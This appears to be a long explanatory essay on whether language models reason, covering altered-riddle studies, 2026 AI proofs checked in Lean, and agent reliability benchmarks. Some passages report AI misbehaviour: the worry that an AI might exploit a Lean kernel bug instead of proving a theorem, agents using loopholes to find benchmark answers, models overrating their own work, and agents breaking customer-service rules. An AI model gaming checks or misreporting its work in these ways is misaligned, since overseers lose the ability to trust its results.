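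The claim that models can solve only puzzles they have seen is now hard to defend. The scores do not show which rules the models use, which was Beger's question, since o3 also scored well. But an accidental rule is less likely to help a player complete several levels of an unfamiliar game than to produce one correct grid.

### How people do on altered problems

Critics often assume that a small change to a problem would not confuse a person who understands it. Two 2026 studies tested people as well as models.

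In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each.

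| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if the original trick were still there. To test whether memorisation was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they could recite, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles. This is some of the clearest evidence of pattern matching in these studies, because the altered riddles are easier than the originals and the errors correlate with memorisation.

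It applies to models answering quickly, though, since none used extended reasoning and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that most of the altered riddles had been changed. The comparison with people is also uneven, because few participants knew the original riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues left out the answers of those who did. Someone who had known the cowboy riddle since childhood might also say that the horse was called Friday before noticing the change.

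In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that small changes to a problem easily mislead people too. They asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday situations. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people and models often get this wrong. People also reasoned better about being north or south of a city than of a painting, although the logic is the same.

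People averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. A 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored only 61%, but its errors resembled people's more closely than any other model's did. Gemma and people mostly did badly on the same kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.89. A second group of people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even gave reasons for them, so carelessness does not explain the human errors.

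Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found that some neurons responded to the abstract structure of a situation and others to its particular content, such as whether it involved a city or a painting. Disturbing the content neurons reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than disturbing the structure neurons did. They conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. The evidence is much more direct for models, because the researchers disturbed neurons only in the models.

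Irrelevant details mislead people too, so an occasional failure of this kind cannot rule out reasoning in a model. But making the same mistakes as people does not show that a model reasons, because both may be relying on familiar patterns when they make them. What causes the errors matters more. A mistake late in a long list of moves, or one caused by a badly worded clause, is weak evidence against reasoning because a person who knew the method could easily make it. When a model answers an easy question with the memorised solution to a different one, as the models did with the altered riddles, it is much more likely that the model was not reasoning about the question at all.

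## What AI proofs of open problems show about reasoning

A model can fail on an altered puzzle by giving the answer it remembers for the original, but an open problem has no such answer to remember. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, including the three below, which differ in how much people contributed and how the results were checked.

### Points at distance one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Arranging the points in a square grid gives many such pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, two points are 1 apart whenever one lies 8 steps across and 1 up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up, because 8² + 1² and 7² + 4² both equal 65. Counting every direction, each point far from the edge has 16 partners, which makes about 8*n* pairs. If the spacing is 1/√1,105 instead, each of these points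 has 32 partners.

The number of pairs on a grid can therefore grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For every ε above zero, however small, he expected the largest possible number of pairs to satisfy

$$f(n) \le C\,n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

for some constant *C*. The best limit that anyone had proved was much weaker, with an exponent of 4/3, and it dated from 1984, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

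OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014, so the conjecture fails for ε = 0.01. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

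People supplied the question and the earlier mathematics that the model used. The mathematicians Noga Alon, Tim Gowers, Arul Shankar and Jacob Tsimerman verified the proof, according to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026). Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

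### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with at most three variables, and has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, and the simplest algorithm tries every one, as *Satisfiability* explains. Better algorithms lower the base, and the record in August 2026 was about 1.307^*n*, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30, but doubling the number of variables still squares the number of steps.

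The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no algorithm could avoid this kind of growth. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too. Refuting it required an algorithm with running time 2^*o*(*n*), where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as *n*/log *n* does. For any constant *c* above 1, even 1.0001, such an algorithm takes less time than *c*^*n* once *n* is large enough.

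On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation by one of its models. It came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Experts could evidently follow the argument quickly.

Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so it could not have copied the idea from that release. Neither refutation settles whether P equals NP, because 2^*o*(*n*) can still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

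### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out. There is a standard estimate, li(*x*), for the number of primes up to *x*. If *P*(*x*) is the true number, the hypothesis amounts to a limit on the error, which for *x* above about 2,700 can be written as

$$|P(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| \le \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{25}$$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The formula's limit on the estimate's error is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263. Checking more numbers could never prove that the limit always holds.

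Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalisation of it. He released 17 million lines of code instead of a readable paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check.

Alpöge described the idea in a short note, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The idea comes from a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, even if repeated roots are counted each time, as 2 counts three times in (*x* − 2)³. So if you can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 in which every point with some property counts as a root at least ten times, at most 100 points have that property.

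A root counts ten times if the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method does not carry over directly to the original problem. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. They chained these lifts together so that each one served roughly the same purpose as counting a root once more. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

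He says he had the idea of combining two methods from a much simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then outpaced him. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Claude had failed at the problem before. Anthropic reported in August that Claude, when asked to solve it, had instead produced a smaller new result about the function Riemann studied.

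### What Lean certifies

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. The check does not depend on whether the reader trusts the author or whether anyone understands the argument.

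The experts whom Quanta Magazine asked could not make sense of Alpöge's note, and one said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

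One reason for using several checkers was the worry that an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug in the kernel than to prove the theorem. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, calls this risk theoretical in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He has never seen an AI agent try such an exploit unless someone asked it to.

A more common problem is that the code proves something other than what readers assume. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Buzzard counts about 38 results whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that the code did (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary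 from the paper.

The code can also prove the theorem by a different argument from the one in the text. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this in the proof that accompanied an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still contain mistakes.

Lean certifies only the result, and its kernel would accept the same file from a mathematician, a language model or a program that tried steps at random. The length of a file also doesn't show how much new thought went into it. Anthropic had Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved in the 1990s. The agents took eleven days and, by Hales's figure, wrote 13 million lines. The only mathematics the staff wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.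 Alpöge has admitted that his own code is full of junk, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026).

### Why nobody could have retrieved these proofs whole

The case for reasoning is that nobody had proved these results before, so a model had no proof of them to copy from its training text. An error also does much more damage in a proof than in most writing. Buzzard notes that OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A system that produces a long and valid proof of something new has reached a conclusion that follows from what it was given, which is one of the ordinary meanings of reasoning.

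Companies may announce only the problems that suit their models. This is a fair concern about the October papers, since we don't know how many other problems OpenAI's models tried. It is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that for decades people had named it in advance as the mathematical result to watch for.

A model that works by approximate retrieval could still find a new proof by retrieving familiar steps and combining them in many ways, while a checker throws out the failures. Kambhampati, who holds the retrieval view, told Quanta Magazine that the best systems often work well partly because ordinary software guides them and checks their output.

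How much this could explain depends on when the checking happens. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of a right step | Average attempts at the whole proof, with a check at the end | Average attempts at single steps, with a check after each |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.7 | 1,001 |
| 99% | 23,000 | 1,010 |
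| 90% | 6 × 10^45 | 1,111 |
| 50% | 10^301 | 2,000 |

If a proof is checked only at the end, repeated sampling has almost no chance of working unless the model is already very good at each step. Even a poor model would finish if a checker could tell it after every step whether that step was the *right* one, as the last column assumes, but Lean checks only whether a step is valid. At any point in a proof, endless valid steps lead nowhere, such as adding zero to both sides of an equation. In these systems, the few steps that help are picked mostly by the model, or by a person guiding it.

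It therefore matters whether a system had a proof assistant during the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, so its successes may depend heavily on the checker. The unit distance model provides clearer evidence of a model's own reasoning. When Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean might have verified its results, OpenAI's Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". The magazine describes the model as solving the problem in one shot. Without an outside program to catch its mistakes, the model must have made very few or found and fixed most of them itself.

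The other two results are harder to classify. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, which is evidence for the theorem but doesn't show how the proof was found. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the main ideas came before the code. But Claude almost certainly relied on Lean to reject many faulty drafts while writing the 17 million lines.

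### Whether mathematicians do anything different

Mathematicians also work by recombining familiar steps, trying many times and checking the result. Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but he didn't think any person should get credit for the solution. According to an article from the Mathematical Association of America, the model succeeded because it took seriously the possibility that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

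So the reply may be right about how the models work, but it is no longer a reason to deny that they reason, unless we are also willing to deny that most mathematicians do. The process could still be very different. A model might try thousands of routes where a person tries five, or choose its next step by a resemblance to old proofs that no person would notice. In the 1990s brute-force search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, although it didn't work the way he did. We can't tell from a proof which process produced it.

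Mathematicians also want more from each other than valid proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports that many mathematicians feel proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and become a worse proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. He wants universities to give credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden University, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally has the idea, takes responsibility for the work and can answer further questions about it, and that a language model can't do all of this.

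The three results differ in how well people understand them. The proofs about 3-SAT were clear enough for others to simplify in days. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day, and expects people to take some time to extract the argument. He thinks it helps that they can ask Alpöge. Claude proposed the length of the chain before anyone had written the proof, which suggests that it had a usable grasp of the method even though people have yet to digest the argument.

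### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, whose group found that o3 often solved grid puzzles using unintended rules, accepts that reasoning models work. She compares them with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands. But she told Quanta Magazine that people can trust such systems only if they reach the right answers for the right reasons, and that this matters beyond the fields where answers can be checked.

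How a model found a proof hardly affects whether to believe the result, because the proof can be checked. If Claude had reached the Riemann proof by a series of accidents, the proof would be just as valid. Where nobody can check the answer, we have to rely on the system's record, which is a good guide only if whatever produced the earlier successes also works on the new case. A model that advises on mergers or interprets ambiguous experiments might have been right 50 times because of a pattern that fails on the 51st. A person who gave the right advice for bad reasons would be no more trustworthy, but we can usually question people and watch them work. A model's chain of thought is a poor substitute because it may leave out what determined the answer.

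In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that is harder to check, using tasks from its own research and operations. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

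On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. One organisation judged them by its own standards, and another employer might have marked them differently. It also tested commercial models, while the proofs came from internal ones, sometimes with an expert's help. Still, a 17-point gap between two models that tie on benchmarks is a good reason to doubt that impressive scores or proofs carry over to ordinary work.

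Much of the contrast probably arises because proofs can be checked reliably. A mathematical system can make thousands of bad attempts and still succeed if Lean or a careful referee rejects them. No program can decide which finding in a report matters most, so developers can't easily use automatic rewards to train models to make that judgment, or sample answers until one passes. Using the model as the judge would not have helped on Epoch's tasks, because the models ranked their own output above better work by people.

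## Why a capable model can still be unreliable

A system that searches for proofs can be useful even if it fails many times before it succeeds, but a company that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs the right result for every customer. An agent is a system in which the model itself chooses the next step and which tools to use. An agent is reliable if it behaves consistently and predictably over repeated and varied runs, and a high average score does not guarantee that.

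### How small errors add up

Errors compound over the steps of a task as they do over the tokens of an exact-match answer. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a *t*-step task with probability *p^t*. An agent with 99% success per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% completes it 90% of the time.

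Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

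A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on a test of single steps gains less than one point, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Benchmarks made of short questions can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

The formula's assumptions don't hold for real agents, many of which notice some of their mistakes. If an agent with 99% success per step repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%.

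Failures also tend to cluster. Imagine an agent that makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten but misunderstands the job in the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong. Its average success per step is still 99%, yet it completes about 90% of the tasks because its mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. In both cases the simple formula is too pessimistic. It is too optimistic if a model gets worse as a task goes on, which is what Sinha and colleagues found.

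### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues wanted to test models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one. They gave each model a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the instructions and information the model needed.

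The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

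The success rate per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers of their own and varied the share that were wrong. Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

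Ordinary models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but they still tended to make more mistakes when the history contained errors, an effect called self-conditioning. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

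Self-conditioning means that an agent that has made one error is more likely to make another. It cannot explain why the runs failed so early, because the researchers' strict measure counts a run as failed at its first mistake. It matters more in jobs where mistakes can be repaired.

In a last test, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps.

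Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long, simple tasks, such as those in Apple's puzzle study, should not count as proof that a model cannot reason. Their results support this because the models had the plan and could carry out each step. But success on such a task is only a minimum requirement for real work, where an agent has many possible actions and must often decide for itself what to do.

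### Solving a task once and solving it every time

People who deploy agents often want to know the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed, which researchers call pass^k. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each attempt, its score over *T* tasks is

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

This score falls with more attempts, while pass@k rises because it requires only one success. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores.

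| | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency measures how much the results of repeated runs vary. For a single task, the variance of success and failure is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ¼, when *p* is one half. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

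$$1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

The first agent is easier to deploy, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks. The second is better if a program can check the answers, since it almost always succeeds within five attempts. Without such a check, every customer faces a one-in-five chance of a wrong result, and testing the agent beforehand won't show which customers will get one.

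### When the tools fail

Existing agents fall somewhere between the two. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on tasks such as sorting email and coordinating calendars. Of the 161 tasks in the general category, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% at least once (pass@3) and 70.8% all three times (pass^3). It therefore failed about 19% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on only 10%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, the same pass^3 would have implied a pass@3 of 99.9%.

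Some of the consistent failures have an obvious cause. One task asked the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contained three people with that name. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they picked one without asking. Rerunning such an agent or taking a vote among several runs doesn't help.

Ye and colleagues then made the tools unreliable for three of the models. Each call to a service had a set probability of failing, either by returning an error or by responding a few seconds late. As they raised this probability from 0 to 60%, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but its pass^3 still fell to 56.5%, and the gap between its two scores grew from about 10 points to 20.5. The models could still usually work around the errors in at least one of three runs, but much less often in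 all three.

A failure rate of 60% is far higher than most companies would tolerate in their own services. But lower rates also cause problems on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 averages 14 calls on these tasks, and even if 20% of calls failed, an agent making that many would avoid faults only about 4% of the time. An agent that does long tasks therefore has to recover from faults routinely.

Newer models did better on both measures, but they improved more at solving a task at least once in three tries (pass@3) than at solving it all three times (pass^3). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 on pass@3 and 4.4 points higher on pass^3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.5 and 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.4. The gap between the two measures can widen even as a model improves, because a model that begins to solve a hard task occasionally raises its pass@3 before its pass^3. However,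 judging these models by pass@3 alone would greatly overestimate how much more dependable they had become.

### Four parts of reliability

The most detailed study of the problem comes from a group at Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long treated reliability as something separate from average performance. They divide it into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve scores:

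- Consistency is how similar repeated runs of a task are in their results, their actions, and the time and money they use.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how rarely an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

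The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that may involve searching the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

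Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random choice of tokens, so any remaining variation came from other sources, such as tiny rounding differences on the servers. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with altered data formats, and with a 20% chance of tool faults. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the record of each run for broken rules.

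The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average.

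### Uneven progress

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to go wrong.

Safety improved, with recent models breaking far fewer rules, although charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation. Calibration also improved, meaning that agents' average confidence came closer to their average success rate. But on GAIA, their confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check first.

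Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders, and their use of computing resources varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Most agents coped well with faults in their tools, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The result on faults does not necessarily contradict *Claw-Eval*, because the two studies measured different things. Rabanser's score compares average accuracy with and without faults, so it can stay high while an agent's chance of succeeding every time falls. *Claw-Eval* also used much higher fault rates.

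The first version of the Princeton paper measured outcome consistency incorrectly, scoring any task as zero unless all five runs agreed. In the published version, an agent that succeeds on a task four times out of five scores 0.36 for it. The researchers also closed several loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file on the web.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected results. In late November 2026, its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not yet cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable. These are the scores of the most and least accurate of the 15 agents.

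| | Most accurate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Calibration | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The least accurate agent has high outcome consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The most accurate agent's consistency of 0.85 means that roughly 16–23% of tasks had mixed results over the five runs. The score for telling successes from failures is the chance that the agent was more confident in a successful run than in a failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the most accurate agent's confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

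Accuracy rose by 63 points and reliability by only 16, partly because of the scales used to measure them. Accuracy can start near zero, but an agent that succeeded on each task half the time would still average 0.2 for outcome consistency over five runs, because five runs can't split evenly. Most agents also began with nearly perfect scores for coping with faults, which left little room to improve. The figures therefore don't show that reliability improved only a quarter as fast as accuracy.

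The scores are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score would rise whenever it got more tasks right, even though its stated confidence never changed. Some of the measured progress in reliability may therefore be progress in accuracy, which strengthens the researchers' case that reliability itself has improved slowly.

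### Time horizons

The evaluation group METR describes agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of mostly software problems, then fits a curve to an agent's results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this 50% time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent would succeed 80% of the time.

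A model's time horizon can be much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, were more than twice as long at 50% (4 hours 49 minutes) but almost the same at 80% (27 minutes).

If agents made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. It was less than a fifth for GPT-5 and less than a tenth for Opus 4.5. Both agents failed on some short tasks and succeeded on some long ones, so a task's length is only part of what makes it hard. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of around two hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

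In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer ones became steadily harder. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie near the top of the 2-to-30-minute range, so past growth in horizons may be a poor guide to future growth.

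Horizons have since become much longer and harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The margin of error is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set contained few tasks that long. METR updated its results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is the models' 50% horizon, the usual measure, they would still fail about half of such tasks.

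METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this is a rough estimate because the curve may have a different shape so close to perfect success.

### Whether enough capability would solve the problem

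Reliability is worth measuring separately from capability as long as agents sometimes fail, because it matters whether they fail on a known set of tasks or at random. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

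The objection is stronger for nearly perfect agents. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, perhaps users can tolerate the remaining errors even if nobody can predict them. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, answers that agents working alone on important matters need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day would make 100 mistakes daily at 99%, but only one every ten days at 99.999%. A person who reviews each result can accept a much lower success rate, which is why programmers find coding assistants useful despite their mistakes.

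The researchers do not think language-model agents are on course to reach that level. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. METR's figures allow a more optimistic estimate. If errors came at a constant rate, doubling the time horizon would roughly halve the failures on tasks of a fixed length. With a doubling every 3.6 months, failures would fall tenfold in about a year, and an agent could go from 99% to 99.999% success in about three years. This estimate also assumes that each tenfold cut is equally hard, but it differs on how long each one takes. It is probably too optimistic, because the measured curves are flatter than a constant error rate implies, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those it has measured.

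The Princeton results cannot settle this, because they cover only two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgment of each run, and in *Claw-Eval* a similar judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules caught in five models' runs. Rabanser and colleagues also note that turning off random choice may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

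They tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back. Scaffolds can greatly affect performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Those are average scores, but a scaffold that retries failed calls or asks the user which Zhang they mean could change an agent's consistency just as much. An agent's reliability score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

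## Why many developers build fixed workflows

Most companies that build products on a language model don't retrain it, but they control the software around it. Many of their developers limit what the model decides by writing the order of steps in ordinary code. The code calls the model at set points, for example to read a customer's message or draft a reply.

### The case for putting the logic in code

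Many developers build fixed workflows because they want a product to behave predictably. If a shop gives refunds for 30 days, a programmer can write that rule in one line of code, test it on day 30 and day 31, and rely on it to treat every customer alike. A model with the same rule in its prompt will usually apply it, but it may make an exception for one customer and not for the next, and nobody can trace the difference to a line of code. So the developer keeps the rule in code, uses the model for language and for calling other software, and checks the model's output. The developer doesn't need to settle whether the model "really" reasons, because no important decision depends on the answer.

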